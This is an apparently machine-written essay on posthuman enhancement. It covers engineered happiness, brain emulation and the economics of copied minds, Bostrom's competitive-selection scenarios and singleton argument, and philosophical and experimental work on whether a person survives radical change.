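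A person's set point for life satisfaction can also move. Frank Fujita and Ed Diener followed Germans for 17 years and found that about a quarter ended with a substantially different level of satisfaction. Long unemployment and severe disability often lower it for years. So the evidence supports a strong inherited tendency toward a certain level of satisfaction, which some events can overcome.

One unusual case shows how much a genetic difference might affect pain and emotion. In 2019 scientists described Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman in her seventies who has hardly ever felt pain or anxiety. Two mutations reduce her body's ability to break down a natural chemical that resembles the active ingredient of cannabis. She has sometimes realized she was burning herself only when she smelled the burning, and she often forgets words in the middle of a sentence.

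### Pearce's gradients of bliss

Pearce wants to use biotechnology to abolish suffering, a goal he calls the abolitionist project. He would offer all prospective parents genetic screening and editing, so that the temperament of today's happiest people became normal. Later generations would go much further. He would extend the project to wild animals with *gene drives*, genetic elements that spread through a population faster than ordinary inheritance allows. These could raise animals' pain thresholds and turn predators into herbivores.

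David Pearce imagines a civilisation in which people's moods range from +70 to +100, on a scale where zero is neutral. Because their moods would still vary, people would prefer some things to others, and a drop from 95 to 75 would be a sign that something had gone wrong. He calls these differences in mood "information-sensitive gradients of bliss".

A simple equation separates this proposal from permanent euphoria:

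mood = *b* + *s* × *e*

A person's mood can be modelled as *b* + *s* × *e*, where *b* is her set point, *s* is how strongly events affect her, and *e* is how good or bad events are, from −10 to +10. If *b* is 0 and *s* is 1, her mood ranges from −10 to +10. If *b* is 85 and *s* is 1.5, it ranges from 70 to 100, and she still feels worse when her child is ill. If *s* is 0, she feels the same whether her child is safe or drowning. Pearce proposes to raise *b* while keeping *s* well above zero.

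Bostrom makes the same distinction when he defines a posthuman, because he counts responding appropriately to events as part of emotional capacity. A drug that cut *s* to zero would therefore lower that capacity, however pleasant it felt. Bostrom accepts that people today may be unable to feel much happier for long without becoming manic, but he suggests that an experience that would overwhelm us might be merely "spicy" to a differently built mind.

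A warning may have to hurt to be hard to ignore. The surgeon Paul Brand treated people with leprosy who had lost feeling in their hands and feet and kept injuring them. He built gloves and socks with sensors that beeped or flashed when the pressure was dangerous, but patients ignored the signals. Electric shocks worked better until patients switched them off to finish what they were doing. Brand's failure suggests that replacing pain would be much harder than shifting the whole range of feeling upwards. But he was adding signals to ordinary minds, and a mind designed around gradients of pleasure might not ignore them.

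### Grief and contentment

Many people would object to a life in which a spouse's death lowered someone's mood from 95 to 72. They think grief ought to hurt, because pain is part of understanding what has been lost, and that someone who stayed cheerful couldn't have loved very deeply. Ordinary differences in temperament are evidence against the last claim. In a study published in 2002, George Bonanno and colleagues interviewed 205 older people before and after their spouses died. Nearly half had few symptoms of depression throughout, and their marriages had been no less warm than other people's. Most of them still missed the person and had painful moments. The study shows that love doesn't require long or crippling grief, but not whether love could survive without any pain.

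Another worry is that very happy people would put up with things they ought to change. In Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, the government keeps its citizens docile with a pleasant drug called soma. Depression, however, tends to make people passive, and raising a low mood usually makes them more active. The risk seems greater for people who are already very happy. Shigehiro Oishi, Ed Diener and Richard Lucas reported in 2007 that the happiest people had the most stable relationships, while those slightly less happy had higher incomes and more education and were more politically active. The differences were modest and don't prove that happiness reduced anyone's ambition, but they give some reason to doubt that more happiness improves everything else people value.

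Pearce himself predicts that blissful superintelligences would choose not to understand suffering, because a deep understanding of it would drive anyone insane. He welcomes this, since he wants suffering to become impossible and then inconceivable. But this ignorance would be dangerous if any suffering remained, for example in animals the project had missed or in new kinds of mind, because no one would be well placed to notice it. Keeping *s* above zero would not solve this problem, because people might respond well to changes in their own lives and still have no idea what agony was like for someone else.

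### Changing what one wants

Improving a person's memory leaves her aims mostly unchanged, at least at first, but altering her motives changes the standards by which she will judge the result. If a pill made a violinist indifferent to music and delighted by counting blades of grass, she would afterwards be glad she had taken it. Her gladness would not be evidence that the pill had been good for her, because she would feel it whether or not the pill had been.

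A sensible person might therefore refuse any change that her present values condemn. In a thought experiment popular among AI researchers, Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to murder people, because he doesn't want people to die. The blogger Scott Alexander imagined a gradual version in which each pill makes Gandhi 1% more willing to kill and comes with a million dollars. Gandhi might accept the first for the good he could do with the money. He would then consider the next offer with slightly weaker scruples, and might end up with values he would never have agreed to adopt in one step. Someone who changed her own motives a little at a time would face the same danger, even if she freely chose each change.

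But present values can't always be decisive either. A severely depressed person may sincerely believe that treatment is pointless, and after recovering she can often explain what her illness kept her from seeing. Bostrom compares us to children who can't understand why adults care so much about romantic love. Such children might never mature if they could reject every desire they didn't yet understand.

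The recovered patient has better evidence than the violinist because she can point to facts that don't depend on her new mood, such as friends who were glad to see her and work she could do again. People who altered their motives could look for similar evidence. They could write down in advance what would count as failure, make one reversible change at a time, and ask unaltered friends what they noticed. They could return to their old state for a while before deciding whether to make the change permanent.

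These precautions would work best for modest changes. Pearce reassures conservative audiences that they could keep their values and relationships through a very large change, but he admits that this is "just verbiage". Someone whose parents had chosen her set point before she was born would also have no earlier set point to return to temporarily, though she could compare herself with other people.

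## Minds run on computers: copying, competition and selection

*Whole brain emulation*, also called uploading, would run a detailed copy of a particular brain as software. Someone whose mind ran this way could save a copy before altering her memory or mood, and restore it if the change went badly. Emulation would also make people as easy to duplicate as files. Some of the bleakest predictions about posthuman life start from that possibility, and they don't depend on anyone being cruel or any machine malfunctioning.

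### From brain tissue to software

The most widely discussed method has four steps:

1. *Scan.* Technicians preserve the brain with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice under an electron microscope. This destroys the brain.
2. *Reconstruct.* Software lines up the images, traces every neuron through them and finds the synapses, where neurons pass signals to one another. People then correct the errors. The finished wiring diagram is a *connectome*.
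3. *Model.* Researchers write equations for how each kind of cell responds to its inputs and how its connections change with experience. The scan shows little of this, so they also have to record and stimulate neurons in living animals.
4. *Run.* A computer works through the equations and exchanges signals with a real or simulated body.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) calls a computer model of a brain an emulation only if it behaves like the original brain for the same internal reasons, whereas a *simulation* only has to match the behaviour. A language model trained on someone's diary might imitate her style very well, but if you asked it about a childhood memory she never wrote down, it would probably make one up. An emulation would have the memory or report that it had none.

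Scanning the brain is probably a bigger obstacle than computing power. Images of a whole human brain would fill at least two billion one-terabyte drives, or about 16 million with the best compression so far. For the simulation itself, Zanichelli and colleagues allow 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory for each simplified neuron, so the 86 billion in a human brain would need 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes. Roughly 4,500 to 9,000 top AI chips have that much memory, and the largest data centres contain far more chips than that, though moving signals between so many chips quickly enough would be hard. More realistic neurons would need more memory.

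### Worms, flies and fish

| Animal | Neurons | Largest map showing synapses | What models reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans* | 300 | Whole nervous system | Zigzag crawling, simple sensing |
| Fruit fly | 166,000 | Whole brain and nerve cord | Circuits for feeding and grooming |
| Larval zebrafish | about 140,000 | Whole brain, in draft | Eye control, swimming with a moving pattern |
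| Mouse | about 70 million | 1 mm³, about 0.2% of the brain | Patches of cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | 1 mm³, less than a millionth of the brain | Brain-sized networks that copy nobody in particular |

*A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes the fly map, released in September 2026, as the largest so far by number of neurons, with 125 million connections. Janelia's *Fish Fire&Wire* covers a slightly smaller brain but adds recordings of the same fish's neurons while it was alive. Correcting the fish map should take about 35 person-years of work. A mouse brain is about 500 times larger than the piece that researchers have mapped, according to the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *From the BRAIN Director*. One of the scientists behind the mouse map said of the human brain, "We are not going there anytime soon" (Zimmer, 2025).

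In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walked towards food, stopped to clean itself and began to eat. Its chief executive announced, "We've uploaded a fruit fly." The company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), describes a much more limited achievement. A model of about 140,000 simplified neurons exchanges signals with a virtual body every 15 milliseconds. The team hand-picked a few neurons whose signals make the body turn, walk, groom or feed, and controllers already trained to imitate real flies produce the detailed movements. The model largely lacks hunger, hormones and learning.

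*No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* objects that a simple rule could replace the whole brain model and the video would look much the same. The rule would make the fly groom if it is dusty, feed if it tastes sugar, and otherwise walk. This criticism seems right, so the video can't show whether the brain model was doing anything useful. Earlier work on the model's components is better evidence. One model built from the fly's wiring predicted which neurons respond to particular stimuli, and another, of the visual system, matched real recordings across dozens of experiments.

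The worm *C. elegans* gives more reason for caution. Scientists have had its wiring diagram since 1986, but nobody has a model that reproduces all of the worm's behaviour. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues measured how signals travelled between 23,433 pairs of neurons in the worm's head. The signals often took routes that the wiring diagram didn't predict, because neurons also release chemicals that act beyond their synapses.

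Models of larger brains might tolerate more errors. A commenter on the fly article pointed out that artificial neural networks keep working after engineers delete connections or round off numbers, and suggested that single neurons matter less when there are millions of them. Another replied that such errors are mostly independent and cancel out, whereas a brain model that left out one chemical signal would be wrong everywhere. A tiny dose of LSD, for example, changes a person's whole experience. Researchers can settle this only by building models of small brains and seeing where they fail.

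AI has already made brain mapping far cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues put the cost per neuron at about $16,500 for the original worm map and $100 for recent zebrafish work. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. Superintelligence could plausibly greatly reduce this cost, since preserved tissue doesn't change and many machines can scan it at once. Speeding up the study of living brains would be harder. No one has yet simultaneously recorded the individual activity of even 90% of any animal's neurons. Fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation, which may partly explain the slow progress so far.

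### The assumption that software can be conscious

An emulation might behave exactly like the original person and still have no experiences. Most people who hope to be uploaded assume an emulation would be conscious, because they think consciousness depends on how a brain processes information, not what it is made of.

The philosopher David Chalmers defends this view with a thought experiment. Surgeons replace a woman's neurons one at a time with chips that do the same job. Her behaviour never changes, so she never reports that anything is missing. If her experiences were fading, she would be badly mistaken about her own mind while reasoning perfectly well, and Chalmers finds that hard to believe. His argument has some force, but it assumes that a chip can do everything relevant that a neuron does.

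John Searle argued that running the right program is not enough to produce a mind, just as simulating a storm does not make anyone wet. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory implies that an ordinary digital computer would have almost no consciousness whatever program it ran, because consciousness depends on the machine's physical structure. Some scientists also doubt that brains compute cognition at all, a question two neuroscientists and a philosopher debate in The Transmitter's *Brains aren’t computational machines, so what are they?* (2026).

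Talking to an emulation wouldn't settle whether it was conscious, because it would insist that it was either way. Employers might not care, since an unconscious emulation could do the same work as a conscious one. The economic predictions therefore don't depend on whether emulations are conscious, but the moral importance of those predictions does.

### What copying does to income

Backups could make death from accidents extremely rare. Suppose a woman keeps three copies of her mind in different places, each with a 1% chance of destruction in any year, and replaces any that she loses. Her chance of losing all three in one year is one in a million, compared with about a one in 1,400 chance of death for someone who had only stopped ageing. This assumes that a restored copy would be her, and that the dangers to each copy are independent. A war, a software fault or an unpaid bill could remove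 all three together.

Differences in thinking speed would separate people in a new way. An emulation running a thousand times faster than a brain would experience a year in under nine hours of ordinary time. If a friend with an ordinary brain paused for ten seconds in conversation, the pause would feel like nearly three hours to the emulation.

Copying has the largest economic effects. If someone copies one mind today, both minds tomorrow, all four the day after and so on, there will be 2³⁰, or 1,073,741,824, after 30 days. If total income doubles every *g* days, income per mind after *d* days is

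income = *y* × 2^(*d*/*g* − *d*)

where *y* is the income of the first mind. Suppose *y* is 100 times the cost of running a mind. With no growth in total income, each mind's share falls to that cost after 6.6 days. If total income doubles every month, which would be astonishingly fast, it takes 6.9 days. A month-long doubling time therefore delays poverty by about five and a half hours.

Real copying would be slower because each mind needs hardware. At several thousand chips per mind, a data centre with 100,000 chips could run only 11 to 22 people. The rate of computer production would therefore limit the population. Incomes would still tend to fall, because investors would profit from adding another mind whenever it could earn more than its hardware and electricity cost. Incomes would stop falling only when a mind's earnings equalled that cost, or if output kept growing as fast as the number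 of minds.

Most people could refuse to be copied without changing the result. If one person in a million agreed, 8,000 people would be copied, and 17 doublings would produce about a billion workers.

### Hanson's emulation economy

Economist Robin Hanson's 2016 book *The Age of Em* uses standard economics and social science to predict how emulations, or "ems", would live if they arrived before other kinds of AI could replace human workers. Hanson predicts that most ems would be copies of a small number of exceptionally productive people. They would run much faster than humans, live in a few dense, hot cities and spend most of their time working in virtual reality for wages close to subsistence.

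Ems on low wages would not go hungry, since software doesn't eat, and pleasant virtual surroundings would cost little. But they would have little time to enjoy those surroundings. Employers would often copy a whole team that worked well together. Most ems would be copies made for a short task and then deleted. According to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Hanson compares deleting a copy made a few hours earlier to losing an ordinary copy of a program. Ems whose minds had become too inflexible to earn a living could also be erased, or could use their savings to retire and run cheaply at a very slow speed.

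Humans with ordinary brains would earn no wages and live on whatever they owned. In an economy that doubled every month, $1,000 invested at the general rate of growth would become about $4 million in a year. In a list of objections to Hanson for Econlib (2016), fellow economist Bryan Caplan accepts that humans would enjoy "immense prosperity" in this scenario. That prosperity would depend on humans having something to invest before wages vanished, and on the ems respecting humans' property claims.

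Caplan's main criticism is of how Hanson portrays the ems. Hanson infers how they would live from how humans live, but he also says that employers would copy a tiny, unusual group of humans. In another piece for Econlib (2016), Caplan argues that employers would choose the most robot-like people, such as humble workaholics with hardly any private life. If so, most of what Hanson says about love and religion among ems would be wrong. Hanson can reply that many of today's most productive people have families and friends, and may need them to work well. This defence is reasonable as long as employers can only copy people as they are.

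Hanson's picture needs a long period in which engineers can run minds but barely alter them. The blogger Scott Alexander argues, in a review reprinted on Slate Star Codex Abridged, that if engineers could also edit minds, fierce competition would remove everything that wasn't as productive as possible, including love, family, art and hobbies. Hanson's picture also needs emulation to come before other powerful AI, which now looks unlikely. Researchers are still struggling to emulate a worm, while AI systems that aren't copies of anyone's brain are solving famous problems in mathematics. Those systems are also easy to duplicate, so the argument about wages applies to them as well, and human workers might lose their incomes even if nobody is ever uploaded.

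### Two futures that competition might select

In "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), Bostrom described two futures in which technology keeps improving while competition removes everything that makes life worth living. He assumed that people would learn to take minds apart.

His "mindless outsourcers" begin as uploads who find that they can connect parts of one mind to parts of another. An upload can hire an expert arithmetic module to do its accounts, then a language module to express its thoughts, and finally an executive module to make its decisions. Each step saves money. Uploads who insist on thinking for themselves may enjoy it, but they compete poorly with those who outsource, as people who grow their own vegetables would with farms. Eventually the world might contain structures far more intelligent than any human, but no conscious beings.

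*Technology will destroy human nature* (Sotala, 2012) extends this argument to other limits that have protected human nature so far and that technology may remove. Sotala compares the result to "Spiegelman's monster". In an experiment published in 1967, Sol Spiegelman and colleagues put a virus's genetic material into test tubes with the enzyme that copies it, and repeatedly selected the molecules that were copied fastest. After 74 rounds, the genetic material had lost 83% of its length and could no longer infect anything. The virus didn't need the genes for the enzyme because the researchers supplied it.

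The experiment shows how quickly selection can discard what an environment makes unnecessary, but not that consciousness is unnecessary. If efficient planning requires the same kind of processing that produces experience, outsourcing would move consciousness into the hired modules instead of eliminating it. Nobody knows whether planning requires such processing, so Bostrom's first scenario is a real possibility, but there is no good estimate of how likely it is.

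In Bostrom's second scenario, "all work and no fun", the workers stay conscious but have lost humour, play, friendship and anything else they once did for its own sake. One hopeful reply is that such behaviour is useful, since people may have evolved music and wit partly to show others how healthy and clever they were. Bostrom answers that minds made of software might prove their abilities using fewer resources, for example by letting an employer inspect them.

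Such workers might not be miserable. In *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, an excerpt from his book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2017) warns that emulated workers may not feel the way readers would about endless work without their families. Employers would probably choose people who loved their jobs, and emulations would have no injuries or illnesses. But competition would favor happy workers only if happiness improved their work. If anxiety produced slightly better results, anxious workers would become more common.

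### Dying out and shrinking to nothing

Bostrom distinguishes two ways competition could defeat beings who spend some of their resources on things they value for their own sake. They could die out, or they could survive and even prosper while their share of the world became tiny.

Suppose two groups start with equal wealth. One reinvests everything it can and grows by 4% a year, while the other spends a little more on music and holidays and grows by 3%. After 1,000 years, the second group would be nearly seven trillion times richer than when it started but would own only about one part in 16,000 of the total wealth. Physical limits would stop growth on that scale long before then, but a smaller difference in growth rates over a longer period would have a similar effect on each group's share.

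Whether the second kind of defeat is a disaster depends on ethics as well as economics. The second group has little to complain about on a person-affecting view if its members are safe and rich. On an impersonal view, the defeat could still be a disaster, because almost everything the future could have contained has gone to beings whose lives may be worth little.

### The case for a singleton

Individuals can't prevent either outcome by opting out, because those who take part will outgrow them. A country that restricts copying has the same problem if its rivals allow it. In an interview with Gizmodo, Hanson says that places with high minimum wages for ems would struggle to compete, and that business owners would evade the law by secretly copying themselves. Stopping them might take draconian enforcement. In Afflictor's *A Few Places Will Let Ems Go Wild*, he also predicts that some places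 would impose hardly any limits.

Bostrom concluded that if competition does favour worthless forms of life, only a *singleton*, a world order with a single highest decision-making power, could reliably stop it. A singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine or an effectively enforced set of global rules. It could tax or forbid the forms of life that were crowding out better ones, but it would have to do so everywhere, including any settlements in space, for as long as the competitive pressure lasted.

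Secure property rights offer some protection without a singleton. Humans or pleasure-loving uploads could live on their investments even if nobody wanted their labour. Hanson expects ems to respect those investments because the same laws would protect their own savings. This might hold for a while, but if ems ran a thousand times faster than humans, the laws would have to last through 80,000 subjective years of em politics in one human lifetime. Property rights also wouldn't stop the owners' share of the world's wealth from shrinking.

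A treaty to limit copying is more promising than Hanson's remarks suggest, at least early on. If each mind needs thousands of chips, inspectors can look for data centres and monitor chip factories instead of searching for hidden files. Enforcement would become much harder once a mind could run on a desktop computer. Bostrom could reply that a treaty binding every country indefinitely would itself be a singleton. That is true under his definition, but it makes his conclusion less striking, since almost any arrangement that worked reliably everywhere would qualify. It is more useful to ask how much power the arrangement would need, and inspecting chip factories requires far less than governing the world.

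Small groups could also survive if defence took far fewer resources than attack. If it took a tenth as much, a group could hold out against a rival with ten times its wealth. In the example of the two groups, though, the slower one would fall below a tenth of the other's wealth in about 240 years, and even a thousandfold defensive advantage would last only about 715 years. Defence would protect the slower group permanently only if the faster one ran out of room to grow before its lead in wealth exceeded the defensive advantage.

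Carl Shulman has argued that people who value happiness needn't fall behind. They can work and expand as fast as anyone else for now, and save the enjoyment until there are no more resources to claim. Since the universe will last for billions of years, even a million years of postponed fun would be a small loss. This is the best reply to Bostrom's second scenario. It requires a group to keep its aims through an immense period in which it almost never acts on them. People are bad at this, but carefully designed minds might manage it. The reply is less help against the first scenario, because unconscious minds might need fewer resources to run.

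A singleton's mistakes would apply everywhere, with no neighbouring countries to criticise them, take in refugees or show that another policy works better. A ruler with copyable, tireless and loyal officials might also never face a successful revolt. Bostrom recognised that a singleton would reduce some risks and increase others. Creating one too early could make bad values permanent. Waiting could make it impossible to create one, because the minds that benefited most from unlimited copying would soon outnumber everyone else and have a strong incentive to oppose limits.

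## Whether the person who changes survives the change

Backing up a mind protects someone from death only if the restored copy would be the same person. Longer life and greater intelligence raise a similar doubt, because a person might change so much that someone else would receive the benefits. The level 4 objection is based on this doubt.

Bostrom illustrates the difficulty by comparing the composer Joseph Haydn with an ordinary man he calls Joe Bloggs. Even if Haydn had the better life by Bloggs's own standards, it doesn't follow that Bloggs should want to become Haydn. If doctors gradually reshaped Bloggs's body and mind until they matched Haydn's, Bloggs would lose his personality and all his memories, aims and skills. The world would have a second Haydn, but Bloggs might be gone, and since his life was worth living, that would be bad for him.

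### What survival might consist in

"The same person" has two meanings. When a friend comes back from a year abroad with new opinions and habits, people may say she isn't the same person, but they don't think the original woman has ceased to exist. She is still *numerically* the same person, whereas identical twins are two people, however alike they are. Bloggs is worried about numerical identity.

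On the organism account, a person is a living human animal and survives as long as that animal does. Psychological accounts go back to John Locke, who argued in the 1690s that memory makes a later person the same as an earlier one. Thomas Reid objected with the example of a general who remembers capturing an enemy flag as a young officer. The officer remembered being flogged as a boy for robbing an orchard, but the general has forgotten the flogging. Locke's account then leads to a contradiction, because the general is the same person as the officer and the officer is the same person as the boy, but the general is not the same person as the boy.

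Philosophers have since distinguished two relations that Locke treated as one. *Psychological connectedness* consists of direct links of memory, intention and character between a person at two times. *Psychological continuity* is an unbroken chain of overlapping links, even if no direct link joins its two ends. The general is continuous with the boy but only weakly connected to him. Connectedness comes in degrees, so it can't be identity, but it may still be what people have most reason to care about.

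| What matters | A thousand years without ageing | Far greater intelligence in the same brain | Destroying the brain and running one copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same organism | She survives | She survives | She dies |
| Continuity | She survives | She survives if enough links hold at each step | She survives |
| Connectedness | Her link to her early self fades | Depends how much of the old mind remains | The link is as strong as before |

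Running two copies creates a problem for the continuity account. The copies can't both be the original woman, because they are two people and she was one, and neither has a better claim to be her. So it seems that she has ceased to exist, although she would have survived if one copy had failed to start. The philosopher Derek Parfit found it absurd that making two successful copies could be as bad as death. He concluded that what matters in survival is that someone in the future is connected to you and continuous with you, whether or not that person is you.

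Most people seem to share the premise that one person can't be two people at once. Some earlier experiments suggested that people are willing to treat one person as several at once, but De Freitas and Rips, in *Is Personal Identity Intransitive?*, found that most aren't when they have any reason to favour one candidate for being the original person over another.

On Parfit's view, restoring a backup is about as good as ordinary survival, except that the woman loses whatever she experienced after making it. On the organism account, restoring it creates someone else, in effect a twin made much later. Cleeveley (2024) argues that both answers are right in a sense, because "I" can refer to either a psychological person, who would survive teleportation, or a human animal, who would not. That may be true, but it wouldn't help anyone decide whether to step into the scanner.

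*The personal identity dilemma for transhumanism* argues that people have reason to want to become posthuman only if their own survival matters in the ordinary way, but that uploading and brain implants preserve a person only if identity is a matter of patterns. Anyone who accepts the pattern view must explain why survival is still worth wanting. This is a fair challenge to a person who wants to upload only to avoid death. But on Parfit's view, I still have reason to care about a future person who remembers my life and finishes my work. The dilemma also has little force against treatments for ageing, which keep the same organism alive.

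### Two centuries of small losses

In *Identity, Prudential Concern, and Extended Lives* (2002), the philosopher Walter Glannon argued that a life much longer than the present norm would be undesirable. He held that we have a self-interested reason to care about a future stage of our lives only if memories link it back to us now and our present plans reach forward to it. He thought these links could not span 200 years or so. Harris (2002) summarizes Glannon's view in *A Response to Walter Glannon*: extending our biological lives would not extend our psychological lives to match, and we could eventually lose our identity.

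In a simple model, a woman loses 1% of her remaining connections to her present self each year, so the share left after *t* years is 0.99^*t*. The table also shows the share left if a fifth of the connections never fade, or if better memory cuts the yearly loss to 0.1%.

| Years from now | 1% lost a year | 1% lost a year, but a fifth never fade | 0.1% lost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 82% | 85% | 98% |
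| 70 | 49% | 60% | 93% |
| 200 | 13% | 31% | 82% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 20% | 37% |

Continuity is unbroken in all three cases, because at least 99% of the connections survive from each year to the next. Someone who thinks continuity is enough for survival would therefore say that the same person still exists in the 200th year. Glannon's argument works only if connectedness is what matters. Nobody has measured the real rate of loss, and psychological connections may not be countable, but the first column is a reasonable version of what he had in mind.

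Even if he is right about connectedness, his conclusion doesn't follow. In *Personal Identity and Rationality* (1982), Parfit argued that it need not be irrational to care less about a future self to whom one is less closely connected. Suppose the woman gives each future year a weight equal to the share of connections that remain. If she loses 1% of the remaining connections each year, another 40 years of life are worth about 33 fully weighted years to her, another 200 are worth about 86, and an endless life is worth just under 100. Weak connections could therefore make a very long life less valuable to her now than it first appears, but they can't make it worse than dying at 80, because the later years still add a little value and never subtract any.

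Bostrom replies that he can easily think of projects that would take him hundreds of years. He adds that old people often remember their early adulthood well, and that better memory would remove the worry about forgetting. He also points out that Glannon's reasoning would make it undesirable for a small child to grow up, since adults don't remember being small children and small children don't plan decades ahead.

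The reply about memory is weaker than it looks, because connectedness also includes character and desires. A woman of 600 might remember every day of her twenties but share so little of her younger self's character and desires that the memories seem like someone else's. Bostrom himself says that a very long life would need continued mental growth to avoid becoming static or repetitive, so avoiding Elina Makropulos's boredom may require losing some of the old character.

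Ordinary lives already involve much of this loss. In 2016 Mathew Harris and colleagues compared teachers' personality ratings of 174 Scots at age 14 with ratings made at 77, and found hardly any correlation. Different people made the later ratings, which would hide some stability.

Even so, a person at each stage of a long life can have a reason to want the next. John Harris, who wrote the response to Glannon, later argued that a person at stage A can want to become B, who will remember being A, and B can want to become C, even if C remembers nothing of A. A may also be glad that B will have something to look forward to. This seems right, and it explains why people can reasonably want each next decade without ever wanting to be 900.

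### Seven conditions for changing a mind

Stopping ageing overnight poses no immediate threat to identity. Bostrom says he might worry about not waking up if the treatment went wrong, but not if it worked. The shock of learning that one might live a thousand years might transform one's whole character, but he compares it to the shock of a pardon for a condemned man with one day to live. The pardon gives the man another 40 years, multiplying his remaining life by 14,610, and he may be stunned but doesn't cease to exist.

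Raising intelligence or changing emotions is less straightforward, and Bostrom thinks the answer depends on how it happens. He gives seven conditions under which the case for survival is strongest:

- the change adds capacities or strengthens old ones without sacrificing any;
- it happens gradually over a long period;
- the person freely and competently chooses each step;
- she can still use her old capacities from time to time;
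- she keeps her old memories and many of her basic desires and dispositions;
- she keeps many of her relationships and social ties;
- the change fits the story of her life and her idea of who she is.

These conditions protect different things. Gradual change preserves continuity, but Bloggs could turn into Haydn one memory at a time and end up no more connected to his old self than if it had happened overnight. Free choice at each step doesn't prevent this either, as the example of Gandhi and the murder pills shows. Connectedness depends mostly on keeping old memories and desires. The conditions about relationships and life story concern what philosophers call *narrative identity*, a person's view of her life as a single story that makes sense to her.

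Meeting all seven conditions could be hard. In Bostrom's own example, a woman starting to become posthuman stops spending weekends in the pub with her old friends and finds new ones who want to discuss more serious things, while her abilities are still within the human range. If a modest gain in intelligence can end those friendships, someone with a mind far beyond ours would have trouble keeping human friends.

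Bostrom doesn't require a change to meet every condition. He argues that people should not hold technology to a stricter standard than migration, a new career or a religious conversion, all of which can fail to meet several of them. This is reasonable for changes of similar size. The conditions don't apply to embryo selection, because it doesn't change an existing person.

### Growing up

Bostrom compares becoming posthuman to growing up. An adult has far greater mental powers than a baby and very different emotions, and has lost some abilities, such as learning to speak a new language without an accent. If a person can survive those changes, he argues, she should also be able to survive becoming posthuman, provided the change is no more profound. A definition of identity strict enough to rule this out would also mean that growing up destroys identity, and nobody thinks growing up is a misfortune.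 He adds that if people normally developed into posthumans, we would pity anyone who failed to.

A four-year-old has few settled projects, so she loses little when her ambitions change. At 40 she may have organised her life around a marriage, a faith and a half-written book. Losing the same share of her psychological connections could be much worse for her at 40 than at four, because more of them involve things she has good reason to want to continue.

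Growing up also leads to a form of life that parents already know well, so they can see where the child is heading and help her get there. No posthuman can do that for the first people to change. Bostrom notes that many religious believers already look forward to a radical transformation after death, though they usually trust God to ensure that the person in heaven is still them.

The reasoning behind the remark about pity would also justify changes that aren't good. If people normally turned into contented trees at 50, we would probably pity those who didn't, but that wouldn't make it good to become a tree. The remark does show how much our judgements depend on what we are used to.

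The dilemma still works against Glannon, because it refutes the general claim that a life stage with few links to an earlier one can't be good for the person who reaches it. It leaves open whether an adult who changed as much as a child does would lose something important.

### Promises to other people

Bloggs might have a reason to refuse the change even if he would survive it. Bostrom imagines a Bloggs so devoted to Mrs Bloggs that he would never go against her deepest wishes, one of which is that he not become posthuman. Becoming posthuman might then be bad for him overall, even if it made him healthier and wiser. A solemn promise to himself could have the same effect.

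Bostrom considers this a special case. Most commitments don't rule out becoming posthuman, and a person with greater abilities could often keep them better. This argument is persuasive for tasks, such as finishing a book or paying off a debt. It is less persuasive for a marriage or a friendship, which depends on two people understanding each other. Bloggs could keep every promise he had made and still become someone his wife could no longer talk to. She could change along with him, but then her reluctance to do so counts against his plan.

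A changed person might also stop wanting to keep earlier promises. Parfit described a young Russian socialist who will inherit vast estates and intends to give the land to the peasants. Fearing his ideals will fade, he signs a document giving the land away, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise never to consent, and to regard any later self who asks her to as someone else. If he does ask in middle age, she may feel that only the young man could release her from the promise, and that the young man no longer exists.

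### How people judge identity

Psychologists have tested whether ordinary people think this way. In one of five online studies in *The essential moral self* (Strohminger and Nichols, 2014), 148 Americans read about Jim, an accountant who receives new brain tissue after a car accident. Depending on the version, Jim is unchanged or has lost his memories, his desires, his moral conscience or the ability to recognise objects. Participants rated their agreement that the patient was still Jim, from 1 (completely agree) to 7 (completely disagree). The average was 2.3 when he was unchanged, 2.7 when he couldn't recognise objects, 3.7 when he had lost his memories or desires, and 4.8 when he had lost his conscience.

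In another of the studies, 209 people rated, from 0% to 100%, how much someone would change if a pill removed a single trait. Moral traits averaged 61%, personality 52%, desires 40%, memories 39% and perception 38%. Losing the ability to feel pain scored 58%, which suggests that many people would find David Pearce's plans a greater threat to identity than a better memory. When 79 people imagined meeting an old friend after 40 years, improved planning scored 39% and improved multitasking 32%, while becoming more honest or more generous scored 61%.

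The direction of a change also affects whether people think someone is still the same person. In 1848 an iron rod shot through the skull of Phineas Gage, a railway worker, and people who knew him said he was "no longer Gage". In *Personal identity and the Phineas Gage effect*, Tobia (2015) gave 140 people one of two versions of the story, in which either a kind Phineas becomes cruel or a cruel Phineas becomes kind. On a scale from 1 (the same person) to 7 (a different person), the average was 3.26 when he got worse and 2.61 when he got better. Another 140 people read about Parfit's Russian, and the averages were 3.63 when he gave up his socialist ideals and 2.85 when he changed in the opposite direction.

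The differences are modest, and all four averages are on the "same person" side of the scale. But if approval makes people more likely to see the same person, then the dispute between transhumanists and bioconservatives over whether someone would survive enhancement may actually be about whether it would improve her. Approval isn't the only factor, though, since *Investigating the Moral Self* reports later work which found that moral improvement, like moral decline, disrupts perceived identity more than memory loss does.

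These effects have mostly held up. Feldman and Wong (2025), in *Essential moral self remains unchallenged*, report replicating the finding about moral traits. Schwenkler, Byrd and colleagues, in *One—But Not the Same*, reran the Jim and Phineas experiments and added a question about how many people the story described. The table compares their results for Jim with the original ones.

| What happened to Jim | "Still Jim" rating, original | "Still Jim" rating, rerun | Rerun: counted one person |
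|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 2.3 | 1.9 | 86% |
| No memories | 3.7 | 2.7 | 91% |
| No moral conscience | 4.8 | 3.2 | 93% |

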